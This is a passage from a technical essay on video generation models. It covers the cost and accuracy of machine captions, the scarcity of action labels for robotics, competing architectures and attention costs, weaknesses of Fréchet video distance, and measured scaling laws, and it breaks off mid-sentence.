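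*VidaForge* reports that a captioning model with 27 billion parameters described 10,000 clips in 642 seconds on eight H200s (NVIDIA data-centre processors). That is about half a second of processor time per clip, or 14,300 processor-hours for 100 million clips. Rental prices vary, so the table uses a low and a high price.

| Method | Assumptions | Cost for 100 million clips |
|---|---|---|
| People, one sentence | 1 minute per clip, $15 an hour | $25 million |
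| People, about 250 words | 6 minutes per clip, $15 an hour | $150 million |
| Captioning model | $3 per processor-hour | $43,000 |
| Captioning model | $10 per processor-hour | $143,000 |

At the lower rental price, a caption costs about a twentieth of a cent. The measured time excludes extracting frames from the video, and the estimate excludes engineers' salaries and storage. These omissions don't change the conclusion, because a processor-hour would have to cost about $1,750 before machine captioning became as expensive as human captioning. Even if every clip lasted a minute and needed twelve captions, machine captioning would cost $1.7 million at the higher rental price.

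The table includes a row for 250 words because developers now want long captions. In *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026), a model with only 4 billion parameters writes three descriptions of each clip in a single pass: one of 250 to 300 words, one of 150 to 180 words and one of a single sentence. The longest, which few people could write in a minute, covers appearance, actions, expressions, surroundings, camera work and style.

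Even human captions are affordable for small datasets. At 25 cents each, captions for the roughly 160,000 clips that Furuta and colleagues used would cost $40,000.

When the two papers appeared, captions were expensive only for developers who chose to have people write them, so the premise that captions require a lot of human labour was already out of date. Yang and colleagues, whom both papers cite, had pointed out in February 2024 that developers were using captioning models to label images and video. Panda-70M, a public dataset of 70 million videos with machine-written captions, came out the same year.

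### Errors that come with cheap captions

Machine captions have a different weakness, which is that the video model learns the captioner's mistakes. Suppose that half the clips in a dataset show a bottle moving from left to right and half show the reverse, and that the captioner gets the direction wrong in 10% of them. Then 10% of the clips with the caption "from left to right" actually show the opposite. A video model that matched this data perfectly would disobey the prompt one time in ten. Adding parameters would not help, and neither would more clips from the same captioner. (Developers can make a model follow its prompt more strongly during generation, which favours the more common meaning, but this backfires wherever the captioner is usually wrong.)

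A model can lower its loss by learning captioners' errors, just as it can by learning popular misconceptions in web text. Scaling should therefore help less with instructions that captioners often misread than with those they describe correctly.

Captioners have particular trouble with motion when they see only part of it. The captioner in *VidaForge* processes a sample of frames, so it can miss what happens between them. It also receives camera-movement labels from a second model, and errors in those labels can carry over into the caption. The developers warn that their automatic captions may contain errors and biases.

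To make captions of robot videos more accurate and reduce hallucination, NVIDIA gave the captioner facts that people had already recorded. Depending on the dataset, the prompt included the task description with a human rating of success, step-by-step instructions, or a description of the opening scene. So the best machine captions still draw on human labels, and machine captions are likely to be worst for the recordings that Yang and colleagues complained about, which have no such labels.

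A developer can also pay people to spot-check the captions. Spending a minute on every hundredth caption would cost $250,000 for 100 million clips, more than the captioning itself at either rental price. The checks would measure the error rate but leave the other 99% of captions uncorrected.

Some developers have tried to get more physics into the captions. NVIDIA's team listed visible phenomena from mechanics and fluid dynamics, such as breaking glass, colliding balls and flowing water, collected videos of them, and instructed the captioner to describe the physical process. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) goes further by using a separate filter to select clips that contain physical processes, then adding structured captions that describe the scene, the objects and the order in which they interact. Such captions should help a model connect words with physical events, but they are still verbal descriptions.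 A caption describing one ball striking another, for example, doesn't include their masses or speeds.

### Why actions and physical state stay scarce

Software can estimate some physical facts from video. For *Sekai2*, software reconstructed the camera's path through each scene, and 109,846 of the 134,169 available paths (82%) passed a quality check. NVIDIA used similar tools to find people in its footage and mark their joints. Like captions, these labels are becoming cheap. Mass, friction and gripping force are harder to estimate, because two clips can look almost the same while these quantities differ.

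Real, unedited footage is physically correct by definition, so nobody has to label it for correctness, and selecting it is mostly a matter of removing cartoons and special effects. Such footage can still show a robot failing its task, which makes the human success ratings in NVIDIA's robot data valuable. Generated videos may be physically wrong, so their correctness has to be judged through feedback.

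A model can also estimate action labels. *Cosmos 3* represents each action as a token between two moments of video and trains one model on three tasks: predicting what happens next from the earlier frames and the action (forward dynamics), inferring the action from the frames before and after it (inverse dynamics), and predicting the action and the video together. With inverse dynamics, a developer can record actions for a small set of videos, train a model on them and use it to label a much larger set. An earlier project, Video PreTraining, did this for Minecraft.

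But the accuracy of an inferred action depends on what the video shows. If a Minecraft player walks into a wall and keeps pressing the forward key, the picture stays still, so the video doesn't show the key press. Another approach, latent actions, uses no real labels, and the model learns its own codes for the changes between frames. Genie, a 2024 system, learned controllable game worlds this way from unlabelled footage. Yang and colleagues thought the codes were consistent, but left open whether the method would work for more complex and varied motion.

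Even recorded robot actions are hard to reuse across different robots, because a command for a single arm with a gripper doesn't apply to a robot with two arms and a movable base. *ZimaBlue* (2026), a Joy Future Academy project on controlling robots with video models, defines 100 standard slots for positions, joints, grippers, hands and wheels. Each robot fills in the slots it has, and training ignores the rest. The single-arm robot in DROID, one of the project's datasets, fills 17 slots.

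Recording is also slow. Recording an hour of robot action takes an hour of a robot's time and usually an hour of an operator's. Ten robots running eight hours a day would need 1,500 days to record 120,000 hours. Simulators and games can log every action automatically, but simulated objects do not look or behave quite like real ones. NVIDIA removed game footage from its general training data for that reason.

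### Learning from video without action labels

Developers have therefore looked for ways to do most of the learning on video alone. Liang and colleagues took Stable Video Diffusion, an existing generator, and trained it further on videos of a simulated robot performing 24 kitchen tasks. Then they froze the generator and used action labels only to train a small second network, which turns the generator's internal signals into robot commands.

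With 50 human demonstrations per task, Liang's system succeeded in 63% of trials. Using 300 raised its success only to 66%. One competing system reached 50% with 300 demonstrations per task, and another reached 57% with 3,000. Most of the ability of Liang's system came from learning to generate the videos, since success fell to 9% when the generator received no additional video training.

In another test, the generator was trained on videos of all 24 tasks, but the second network received action labels for only 12. Average success over all 24 was 41%, compared with 21% for a standard method that had labels for the same 12 tasks and could not use the other videos. The standard method needed labels for every task to reach 41%. The unlabelled videos therefore made up for the missing labels on average, but not on every task. Success at opening a double door fell from 96% with full labels to 8%,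 and success at serving a mug of coffee fell from 76% to zero.

The unlabelled videos in this experiment were close to ideal, since they showed the same robot doing the same tasks in the same simulator, with a description of each task. Internet footage offers nothing comparable. *ZimaBlue* is a harder test because most of its video shows people, filmed from their own point of view. Its model first learns to predict such video, then learns from several kinds of robot with recorded actions, and finally trains on DROID, which uses the same arm as the test robot. The developers compared four versions on 12 real tasks for which the model had seen no demonstrations:

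| Data added before the final training on DROID | 8 standard tasks | 4 tasks with changed surroundings | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| 6,000 hours of robot data with actions | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| The same plus 60,000 hours of first-person video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| The same plus 120,000 hours of first-person video | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

Robot data with actions seemed to help most with tasks that needed precise contact, such as closing a microwave, where success rose from 0 to 9 trials out of 10. First-person video seemed to help with multi-stage tasks, such as stacking bowls, and the second 60,000 hours seemed to help mainly when the lighting, background or surrounding objects changed. Each task had only 10 trials, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single figure. The rise from 35.0% to 57.5% in changed surroundings, for example,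 was 9 more successes out of 40.

The labelled data still added more points per hour. The 6,000 hours with actions added 10 points, or about 1.7 points per thousand hours, while the first 60,000 hours of video added about 0.35 points per thousand. On these figures, video without actions is better value if it costs less than a fifth as much per hour, which seems likely. But the comparison depends on the order in which the developers added the data, and they did not test first-person video without the 6,000 labelled hours. All four versions also started from one of Alibaba's video models, so even the first had already learned from a lot of video. The one system that outperformed *ZimaBlue* on RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark, had trained on 100,000 hours of real robot data with action labels.

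Both projects measure whether a robot succeeds, which only indirectly tests whether the generated video is free of errors, but Liang and colleagues do connect the two in their trials on a real robot. With familiar objects in new positions, the robot stood an object upright in only 3 of 10 attempts and stacked cups in 3 of 10. The researchers blame unrealistic video predictions, in which the object never ended up standing or the gripper knocked it over, and suspect that the underlying generator had learned too little real-world physics. More action labels would not have solved this, since the second network can only translate the video it is given into commands.

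## Why video architectures were said to scale less cleanly

The claim that video lacks a dependable architecture is based on what Yang and colleagues wrote in February 2024. They said that language models had converged on an autoregressive design, while video developers were still divided between diffusion, autoregressive and masked models.

"Scales less cleanly" can mean that developers have no agreed design to invest in, or that they can't predict what they will gain by enlarging the design they have. Either can be true without the other, since three rival designs could each improve predictably with size, while a design that everyone uses could gain little from it. Yang and colleagues mostly describe the first problem, which is easier to check because it shows in what developers build. Only measured scaling curves can establish the second.

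### Three ways to produce a video

A diffusion model cleans all the frames of a noisy clip together over many passes. The advantages, according to Yang and colleagues, are that the model can output continuous values, so it doesn't have to round each patch of video to an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and that it can work on many frames in parallel. The main drawback was speed. *Wan* gives about 50 passes for Alibaba's models, which is far fewer than the hundreds that earlier models needed but still slow with a large network. It was also unclear how to make long videos this way. Yang and colleagues warned that diffusion models are sensitive to settings such as the noise schedule, which makes them hard to train and scale.

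Yang and colleagues considered autoregressive models, which generate their tokens in order, easier to train than diffusion models and better suited to long sequences. But a model that produces one token at a time may need tens of thousands of passes for a five-second clip, whereas a page of text takes under a thousand. Errors also accumulate, because the model is trained to predict each frame from real earlier frames but has only its own during generation. If a cup comes out slightly misshapen in one frame, that error becomes part of the input for the next, and the video can gradually become less realistic.

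A masked model starts with all the tokens hidden. On each pass it predicts the hidden tokens, keeps some of its predictions and hides the rest again, so it can produce an image of several thousand tokens in a few dozen passes. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported in *MAGVIT* that their masked video model was 60 times faster than autoregressive models and about 100 times faster than diffusion models.

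Picking many tokens in a single pass makes the model fast, but it picks them independently of each other, which causes what Yang and colleagues call sampling bias. Suppose a ball should roll either left or right, with equal probability, and the model fills in both sides in the same pass. Each side gets a ball half the time regardless of the other, so a quarter of the videos show two balls and another quarter show none. A larger network would not fix this, because 50% is already the correct probability for each side. Using more passes would reduce the errors but slow generation.

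### What longer and sharper clips cost

Diffusion transformers rely on attention, which compares every token with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. In Alibaba's Wan 2.1, for example, the compressor keeps the first frame separate and merges the rest in groups of four, so 81 frames, or five seconds, become 1 + 80/4 = 21 time steps (*Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?*, 2026). The compressor also reduces height and width by a factor of 8, and the transformer then groups the result into blocks of 2 by 2, so each token covers 16 by 16 pixels.

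| Clip | Time steps | Tokens per time step | Tokens | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 frames, 832×480 | 21 | 52 × 30 = 1,560 | 32,760 | 1.1 billion |
| 81 frames, 1280×720 | 21 | 80 × 45 = 3,600 | 75,600 | 5.7 billion |
| 401 frames, 1280×720 | 101 | 80 × 45 = 3,600 | 363,600 | 132 billion |

From the first clip to the second, the number of tokens grows by a factor of 2.3 and the number of comparisons by a factor of 5.3. The longest of these clips lasts about 25 seconds. *WaveAlign* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 took almost three hours to generate it on one H100 processor, and that attention accounted for 86% of that time. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) estimates that even a short clip from the much smaller 1.3-billion-parameter version uses nearly 90 watt-hours, about 2,000 times as much as generating text.

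Total compute rises less steeply with the number of tokens than attention compute does, because the other layers process each token separately. *VMoBA* (2025) gives the compute that Wan 2.1 needs at two resolutions. Going from 512×320 to 832×480 multiplies the tokens by 2.4, the attention comparisons by 5.9 and the total compute by 4.2.

Language models also use attention, but they can store their intermediate results for earlier tokens because those tokens no longer change. Dai and colleagues point out that in a diffusion model every token changes on every pass, so the network has to repeat the full calculation each time. But Alibaba's team found that some results were similar enough from one pass to the next to reuse, and reusing them made its larger model 1.62 times as fast.

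Clip length also complicates the rule that training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. For one clip, *Wan* gives the main cost of the transformer as

L × (p × s × h² + q × s² × h)

where L is the number of layers, s the number of tokens in the clip, h the width of the network, and p and q are constants. Dividing by s gives the cost per token, L × (p × h² + q × s × h), which rises with the length of the sequence. A billion tokens therefore cost more to train on if they come from long, sharp clips than if they come from short, blurry ones. A video developer has to divide the compute between model size, the number of clips, and their length and resolution, while Hoffmann's formula has only model size and data.

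Alibaba's team dealt with this by training first on small images, then on five-second clips at 192 pixels, 480 and finally 720. A clip 192 pixels square has about 3,000 tokens, a twenty-fifth of the number at 1280×720. But at that size, a bottle a tenth as wide as the picture is only 19 pixels across, barely more than one token. The model probably learns little about such objects until the later stages, which take more compute.

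### What the compressor leaves out

Compression makes these sequences manageable but limits what the generator can learn. Wan 2.1's compressor turns 768 colour values (4 frames of 8 by 8 pixels in 3 colours) into 16 numbers. Alibaba left the compressor unchanged while training the generator, so even a larger generator would not receive the details that the compressor drops.

*LiveVAE* (2026) compares how accurately Wan 2.2's compressor and several smaller ones reproduce a video. At 480p, Wan 2.2's compressor reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 35.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.7% of the full brightness range. The least accurate of the smaller ones reached 27.6 decibels, or about 4.2%.

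These averages do not show where the errors are. In Alibaba's own comparison, compressors differed visibly in how well they preserved hair, lips, lettering and fast movement. Compression is unlikely to be the main reason bottles vanish, because a good compressor should still reproduce a real video of a bottle with the bottle in place. It better explains garbled lettering, or blur when a hand touches a cup, since four frames share one time step. *InstructionCrafter* (2026) also attributes difficulties in generating visual instructions to compression over time.

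Stronger compression would greatly reduce the computation that attention requires, but *Seaweed-7B* (2025), a report on training a video model at low cost, found that reconstruction quality depends mainly on the compression ratio and suffers when the ratio is high. For the same number of tokens, compressing the video more in the compressor worked better than having the transformer group the compressor's output into larger blocks.

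### Why quality scores could not pick a winner

It is hard to choose an architecture by training one model of each family with the same compute and comparing their losses, because the losses are in different units. An autoregressive model's loss is usually based on probabilities, and a diffusion model's on squared errors. Even two diffusion models are hard to compare if they have different compressors, because each compressor turns the same video into different numbers for the model to predict.

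Researchers therefore compared the finished videos, often using the Fréchet video distance (FVD). They run real and generated videos through I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions, which turns each video into a list of numbers. Then they compare the two sets of lists:

FVD = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

Here μr and μg are the averages for the real and generated videos, Σr and Σg describe how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower distance means the generated videos resemble the real ones more closely as a group.

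Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, found that FVD depends much more on individual frames than on movement. They made two warped versions of real videos, one with the same distortion in every frame and one with a slightly milder distortion that changed from frame to frame, so the picture wobbled. They say most people would judge the steady version closer to the original, but the wobbling one had the better (lower) FVD, at 310.52 against 317.10. In a larger test with equal frame quality, wobbling raised FVD by 14% for Something-Something-V2, the collection that Furuta and colleagues used, and by only 3.6% for videos of faces.

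According to Ge and colleagues, FVD is not very sensitive to errors between frames because it usually compares videos using I3D, a network that can recognise "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone. When they replaced I3D with a network that had learned from unlabelled video, one kind of wobble raised FVD five times as much as it had with I3D. A bottle that vanishes partway through a video is also an error between frames, so the usual version of FVD could easily favour an architecture that hallucinates more.

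Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, confirmed this bias and examined a different problem with the version for images. More denoising steps improved Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures according to ImageReward, an automatic quality score, but increased their Fréchet distance, where lower is better. Two thirds of the increase came from a shift towards simple scenes with a single subject, which were less like the cluttered reference photographs.

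In 2022, Yu and colleagues reported that a masked model had better Fréchet video distance (FVD) scores than the best earlier diffusion and autoregressive models on three benchmarks, yet most developers later chose diffusion. Alibaba's team writes that Fréchet distances do not align with human perception, although it still used the image version to decide when to lower the learning rate. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports votes by users who compared videos from two unnamed models. These votes reflect what people notice, but they don't isolate the effect of architecture, because commercial models also differ in size, data and post-training.

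### How far developers now agree

*Summer-22B* (2026), a report on training a large video model, describes the field as having "largely converged" on diffusion transformers by March 2026. Dai and colleagues also call the diffusion transformer the dominant architecture. CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo, Wan and OpenAI's Sora all use it. Earlier diffusion models mostly used U-Nets, networks built from convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring pixels. According to *Summer-22B*, transformers made models easier to scale and let developers reuse the infrastructure for training language models.

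OpenAI presented Sora in the same month that Yang and colleagues published their paper, and CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo followed within the year. The paper's description of a divided field was therefore reasonable at the time, but it was already becoming outdated when Soni and colleagues and Furuta and colleagues cited it.

The evidence for convergence is strongest for open models. Seedance 2.0 led a public ranking of video generators in April 2026, but ByteDance describes its architecture only as unified, efficient and large-scale, so outsiders can't tell how closely it follows the common design.

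Some developers also share compressors. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (Ma, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reuses Wan 2.1's compressor for LingBot-Video, a model intended for robotics. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026) adapts an existing image generator to the same compressor, which required replacing the generator's input and output layers. *JVT* (2026) instead applies diffusion directly to pixels.

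In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced some of Wan 2.1's physical errors to the way it encodes position. In their main example, a bouncing basketball's path was largely fixed after 5 of 50 denoising passes. The encoding makes attention weaken with distance across the picture, so once the ball has settled in an implausible place in a few frames, it tends to appear there in nearby frames too, even if a more plausible place lies further away. Adjusting the encoding from pass to pass made the videos more physically plausible. If this explanation is right, other models with the same encoding may share the problem, and adding parameters would not necessarily remove it.

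Developers have also begun to use different architectures again. Ma and colleagues use a mixture of experts, in which part of each layer consists of many small networks and each token passes through only a few of them. This adds parameters without adding much computation per token. They tried 64, 128 and 256 experts, keeping 1.4 billion parameters active per token. The loss fell as the number of experts rose, but going from 128 to 256 helped so little that they chose 128. They write that such designs are still uncommon in video. *Every Query Routes Itself* (2026) notes that Wan 2.2 also has experts, but only two.

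Other developers are trying to keep attention's computation from growing with the square of the number of tokens. Linear attention replaces the comparison of every pair of tokens with a summary of fixed size, so 2.3 times as many tokens need about 2.3 times as much computation. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026), a survey, cites SANA-Video and LinVideo as examples. *ReHyAt* (2026) put a hybrid of ordinary and recurrent attention into the small version of Wan 2.1 and roughly matched the original's total score on the VBench-2.0 tests. But a summary can lose detail, which could matter when an object leaves the picture and has to return unchanged.

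These changes replace parts of the diffusion transformer but keep the overall design. Mixtures of experts are also common in language models, so if using them meant that video architectures had not converged, language model architectures would not have converged either.

Interactive worlds require a bigger change. A standard diffusion transformer generates all frames of a clip together, and later frames influence earlier ones. This can't work in a game, where the next frame depends on a key the player has not pressed yet. Some developers therefore generate video in time order but use diffusion to produce each new part, a combination that Yang and colleagues had suggested. *MAGI-1* (2025) reports on autoregressive video generation at scale, and *Conditional Residual Prediction* describes how to train such a model without a teacher model that processes the whole clip at once. Generating in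 order lets a video continue for as long as the player wants, but it brings back drift.

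## Scaling laws measured on video models

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained autoregressive models on images, video, image-text pairs and mathematics problems, four years before anyone claimed that video scales less cleanly than text. In each case the loss fell smoothly with model size and compute, following a power law (a term like A/N^α in Hoffmann's formula) plus a constant.

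Henighan and colleagues also retrained their image models to classify pictures, and the error rate kept falling smoothly as the models grew, even as the generative loss levelled off. Larger models can therefore keep learning something useful after the loss curve flattens.

By 2024 most video developers had moved to diffusion transformers, which have a different loss, so somebody had to measure the curves again.

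### A fitted curve for diffusion transformers

Yin, Zhao and colleagues published such a measurement in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* in November 2024, between the papers by Soni's and Furuta's groups. Several of the researchers worked at Kuaishou, the company behind Kling. They called earlier research of this kind on video "virtually nonexistent", so Soni's and Furuta's groups had little evidence on diffusion models to cite in either direction.

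The team trained models with 17, 57, 130 and 260 million parameters on 2 to 12 billion tokens from Panda-70M. Each clip had 17 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2,000 held-out clips served to measure the validation loss. For every model size the team tried many combinations of training settings and kept only the runs within 0.02% of the lowest loss. The resulting formula is

L(T, N) = (0.0373/T)^0.2917 + (0.0082/N)^0.3188 + 0.4856

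This has the same form as Hoffmann's formula, with T instead of D for the number of training tokens. The paper does not state the units of N and T, so a reader cannot safely calculate a loss from the formula. But the exponents don't depend on the units. Making the model ten times as large reduces the size penalty by 52%, and training on ten times as many tokens reduces the data penalty by 49%.

To test the formula, the team predicted the loss of two larger training runs. The first used a model with 1.07 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest model in the fit, and trained it on 10 billion tokens. The measured loss differed from the prediction by 0.03%. The second used a model with 0.72 billion parameters and trained it on 140 billion tokens, about twelve times as many as the longest run in the fit, and the difference was 0.15%. These are very good predictions, although the percentages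 look slightly better than they should because they are relative to the whole loss, including the floor of 0.4856 that no model can remove according to the formula.

Comparing these exponents with Chinchilla's 0.34 and 0.28 can't show whether video or text benefits more from scale, because the two losses are in different units. The losses of rival video architectures also differ in this way. If a loss had no floor, reporting its square root would halve the exponent without changing the model. The exponents describe only how predictably each loss falls within its own study.

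### Why the training settings matter

Yin and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is how much data the program averages over before an update. A larger batch makes each update less noisy, but a fixed amount of data then allows fewer updates. From their fits, they estimated that a model ten times as large needs a batch 55% larger and a learning rate 31% lower, and that training on ten times as many tokens requires a batch 6.4 times as large. When they repeated the fit with single images instead of clips, the same increase in tokens required a batch only 41% larger, so settings that work for images can be badly wrong for video.

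To see what happens without tuning, they also trained every model with a batch size of 128 and one learning rate. They then used two methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute (the exponent a in the earlier discussion of Chinchilla). First, they trained several sizes on each of a series of fixed compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. Second, they fitted the loss formula to all the runs and calculated the best size from it. If the formula fits well, the two estimates should agree.

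| Training settings | Exponent from the best runs | Exponent from the fitted formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for each model | 0.4146 | 0.4294 | 3.57% |
| Fixed for all models | 0.5224 | 0.3643 | 30.26% |

With fixed settings, a developer with ten times the compute would enlarge the model 3.3 times by one estimate and 2.3 times by the other. With tuned settings, the estimates are 2.6 and 2.7 times.

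This error can lead to an unnecessarily large model. For a training run of 10^22 calculations, the fixed settings give an optimal size of about 4 billion parameters, while the tuned ones give about 2.4 billion. The smaller model would need around 40% less compute to run, at a similar predicted loss. The 40% figure is an extrapolation, since the largest test run used only about a seventeenth as much training compute.

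Yin and colleagues conclude that video diffusion models are more sensitive to these settings than language models are. But they trained no language models for comparison, and unsuitable settings also distorted Kaplan's early estimate for text, so it is unclear how much worse the problem is for video.

The paper acknowledges that the team used only a constant learning rate, did not vary resolution or frame rate, and measured only loss, because the field had no standard measure of video quality. The team warns that larger models producing higher-resolution video may need a new fit. *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models started from the weights of PixArt, an image generator, rather than from random parameters, so the formula does not count part of their training.

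### A larger family of models

In July 2026, Ge, Jiang and colleagues at Adobe published *Chimera* (this is a different Ge from the one who studied the Fréchet video distance). They trained a family of image and video models from scratch, with 59 million to 19.3 billion total parameters. The models are mixtures of experts, with 8 of 56 experts active for each token in most layers, so they count only the active parameters as N. Three quarters of the attention layers use linear attention and the rest use ordinary attention.

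Tuning every size separately would have taken too much compute, so the team tuned one small model with 22 million active parameters and used it to calculate the settings for each part of the other models. The small model is 512 units wide and 4 layers deep. In a model 2,048 units wide and 32 layers deep, a part that reads the full width has four times as many inputs, so its learning rate falls to a quarter. A filter that always reads the same small neighbourhood of tokens keeps its old rate. Each layer's contribution shrinks to an eighth because eight times as many layers add to the result. With these rules, the best base learning rate stayed near 0.001 across a 56-fold range of model sizes, whereas it varied by a factor of six when all parts of a model shared one learning rate.

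The team estimated the best split between size and data in three ways:

| Method | Images: size exponent | Images: data exponent | Video: size exponent | Video: data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss reached by any run at each amount of compute | 0.505 | 0.484 | 0.564 | 0.431 |
| Best size at each of several fixed budgets | 0.481 | 0.511 | 0.555 | 0.444 |
| Formula fitted to the losses | 0.516 | 0.484 | 0.544 | 0.456 |

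The paper summarises these as 0.48 to 0.52 for images and 0.53 to 0.56 for video, so as compute for video grows, slightly more of it should go to a larger model than to more data. Ge and colleagues suggest that video is harder to model because the network has to track objects and camera movement as well as appearance.

The three methods agree, but they all use the same 30 video runs and would share any error in them. When the team refitted the formula to random subsets of the models, 80% of the results for the video exponent fell between 0.47 and 0.80, a range that includes the even split of 0.5. The range is wide because the amount of training data varied only fivefold across the runs used to fit the formula. The researchers read this fit as support for the direction of the tilt but not for its exact size. However, because the range extends below 0.5, even the direction is uncertain.

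The fitted formula for video also shows how much loss is left to remove:

L(N, D) = 0.124 + 8.07/N^0.330 + 145.2/D^0.394

At the study's largest video budget, 9.5 × 10^20 calculations, the scaling law gives a best size of about 1.4 billion active parameters and a loss of 0.138. All but 0.014 of that loss is the floor, which more compute can't reduce. Ten times the compute, split in the best way, would reduce the 0.014 to about 0.009, a predictable gain that lowers the total loss by only 3.5%.

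Tuning the training settings reduced compute more than any single design change. Ge and colleagues compared how much compute models with 2 billion active parameters needed to reach the same loss. A copy of Wan 2.1's design needed 4.29 × 10^20 calculations, and a basic version of the new design needed 2.55 × 10^20. Adding experts reduced this to 1.76 × 10^20, and adding extra connections between layers reduced it to 1.50 × 10^20. Calculating the training settings part by part then reduced it to 0.63 × 10^20, a 2.4-fold reduction.

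### Where ten times the compute should go

The exponent for the best model size is easier to compare across media than the loss exponents. A model with a lower loss than another also has a lower square root or logarithm of the loss, so measuring loss on a different scale doesn't change which model size is best for a given compute budget. The table shows what each estimate implies for a developer with ten times the compute, assuming that compute is proportional to model size times data.

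| Study | Size exponent | Growth in model size | Growth in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, video | 0.4146 | 2.6 times | 3.8 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, text | about 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Ge and colleagues, images | 0.48 to 0.52 | 3.0 to 3.3 times | 3.0 to 3.3 times |
| Ge and colleagues, video | 0.53 to 0.56 | 3.4 to 3.6 times | 2.8 to 3.0 times |

The two video studies fall on opposite sides of the language result. A developer who now trains on 100 million clips and gets ten times the compute would need about 385 million clips by the 2024 estimate, or 275 to 295 million by the 2026 one. Captioning the extra 100 million or so clips would cost at most around $160,000 at the machine-captioning prices worked out earlier, but finding them would be harder. The difference between the estimates grows with scale. With a thousand times the compute, the developer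 would need 57 times as much data by the 2024 estimate and 21 to 26 times as much by the 2026 one. If the 2024 estimate is right, a shortage of footage will limit video models sooner than a shortage of text limited language models. This would affect robotics most, since recorded actions are already scarce there.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. The 2024 models were small, started from an image generator and processed 17 frames at a time. Adobe's models started from scratch, processed 81 frames, and used mixture-of-experts layers and mostly linear attention. The 2024 exponent came from fixed compute budgets that covered only a twentyfold range, up to 6 × 10^18 calculations. Adobe's rules for transferring settings don't cover batch size, which Yin and colleagues found should grow steeply with the amount of training. In both studies, poor tuning raised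 the exponent when researchers read it off the best runs. Adobe's image exponents rose from about 0.5 to 0.58 and 0.59 without the transfer rules. An unsuitable batch size in the longer runs might partly explain why Adobe's results favour larger models, though nobody has tested this.

The difference may also be mostly noise. Yin and colleagues' loss exponents imply a size exponent of 0.2917/(0.2917 + 0.3188), or 0.48, under the simple assumption about compute used in the table. That is higher than either figure they give and inside Adobe's interval. Their image formula implies 0.59 by the same calculation, so in their data the best model size grows faster with compute for images than for video, the reverse of Adobe's finding. An even split remains a reasonable guess for video, as neither study gives a strong reason to abandon it.

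Adobe's team also tested different ratios of images to video clips. Loss on images was lowest with three to four images per clip. Loss on video was lowest with one image per clip, the highest share of video the team tried, so images evidently can't replace footage when the aim is to predict video.

### Predicting a driving model with 9 billion parameters

Developers of driving models can't simply collect more footage, because recording is expensive and privacy law restricts it. Besnier and colleagues, at the French company Valeo, therefore asked in August 2026 how well models could perform with a fixed collection of 5,500 hours. They cut the footage into 2.5-second clips and used about 6.3 million of them to train diffusion models from scratch to continue a video from its first frame. They did more than 200 training runs across eleven model sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters.

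With 10 million clips seen in training, the loss followed

L(N) = 0.0595 + 0.1041/N^0.2125

with N in millions of parameters. For each size separately, they also fitted how the loss falls with longer training. The average exponent there was 0.74, much steeper than the 0.21 for size, so training longer is the quickest way to improve a given model. But a steep curve also flattens early. Their fit for the 1.1-billion-parameter model puts its loss at 0.083 after 10 million clips and 0.079 after 100 million, close to a floor of 0.078. Larger models have lower floors, which is why the best use of a growing budget still includes a larger model.

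Before training a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times the largest in the fit, the team predicted a loss of 0.0753 after 10 million clips. The model reached 0.0781 after 12 million. The team's reported error of 3.6% is accurate for the total loss, but the prediction was further off for the improvement. Going from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters should have reduced the loss by 0.0075 but reduced it by only 0.0047, a little over 60% of the expected gain. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the training settings, because they had to cut the learning rate to a tenth partway through to keep the large model stable. That explanation fits the other two studies well, but it also means that the formula could not account for a problem that appeared only at the larger size.

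The team tested whether repeated clips can replace new footage by training a model with 135 million parameters on 12.5 million clips each time, drawn from smaller and smaller parts of the collection. Using 55 hours of footage instead of 5,500, which meant repeating each clip about 200 times, raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. At 5.5 hours and nearly 2,000 repetitions, the loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that repetition does diffusion models little harm because each pass adds different noise to the clip, so the model trains on a slightly different example. The increase of 0.0041 is still equal to most of the improvement the team got from doubling the size of this model. Driving footage is also unusually uniform, and a larger model would probably start to suffer after fewer repetitions. Still, the growth in training data in the table above need not all come from new footage.

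Models with lower loss also produced better pictures in this study, with one exception. As models grew from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, the usual Fréchet video distance got slightly worse, from 33.9 to 37.2, while a version based on a different network improved from 89.5 to 75.9. In 5-second sample videos, models below 20 million parameters quickly lost track of objects, and only the largest stayed coherent to the end.

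### Predicting features instead of pixels

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) extends the evidence to far more compute, but for another kind of model. A separate, fixed network turns each camera picture into a grid of numbers that describe its content, and the model predicts how these numbers, rather than the pixels, will change when a robot acts. A robot can then try out actions in the model and choose those that bring the prediction closest to a picture of the goal. The models had 22 million to 8 billion parameters and trained on 15,022 hours of robot video, 6,692 of them with recorded actions.

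An ordinary power law fitted these models less well than a curve whose exponent changes with compute:

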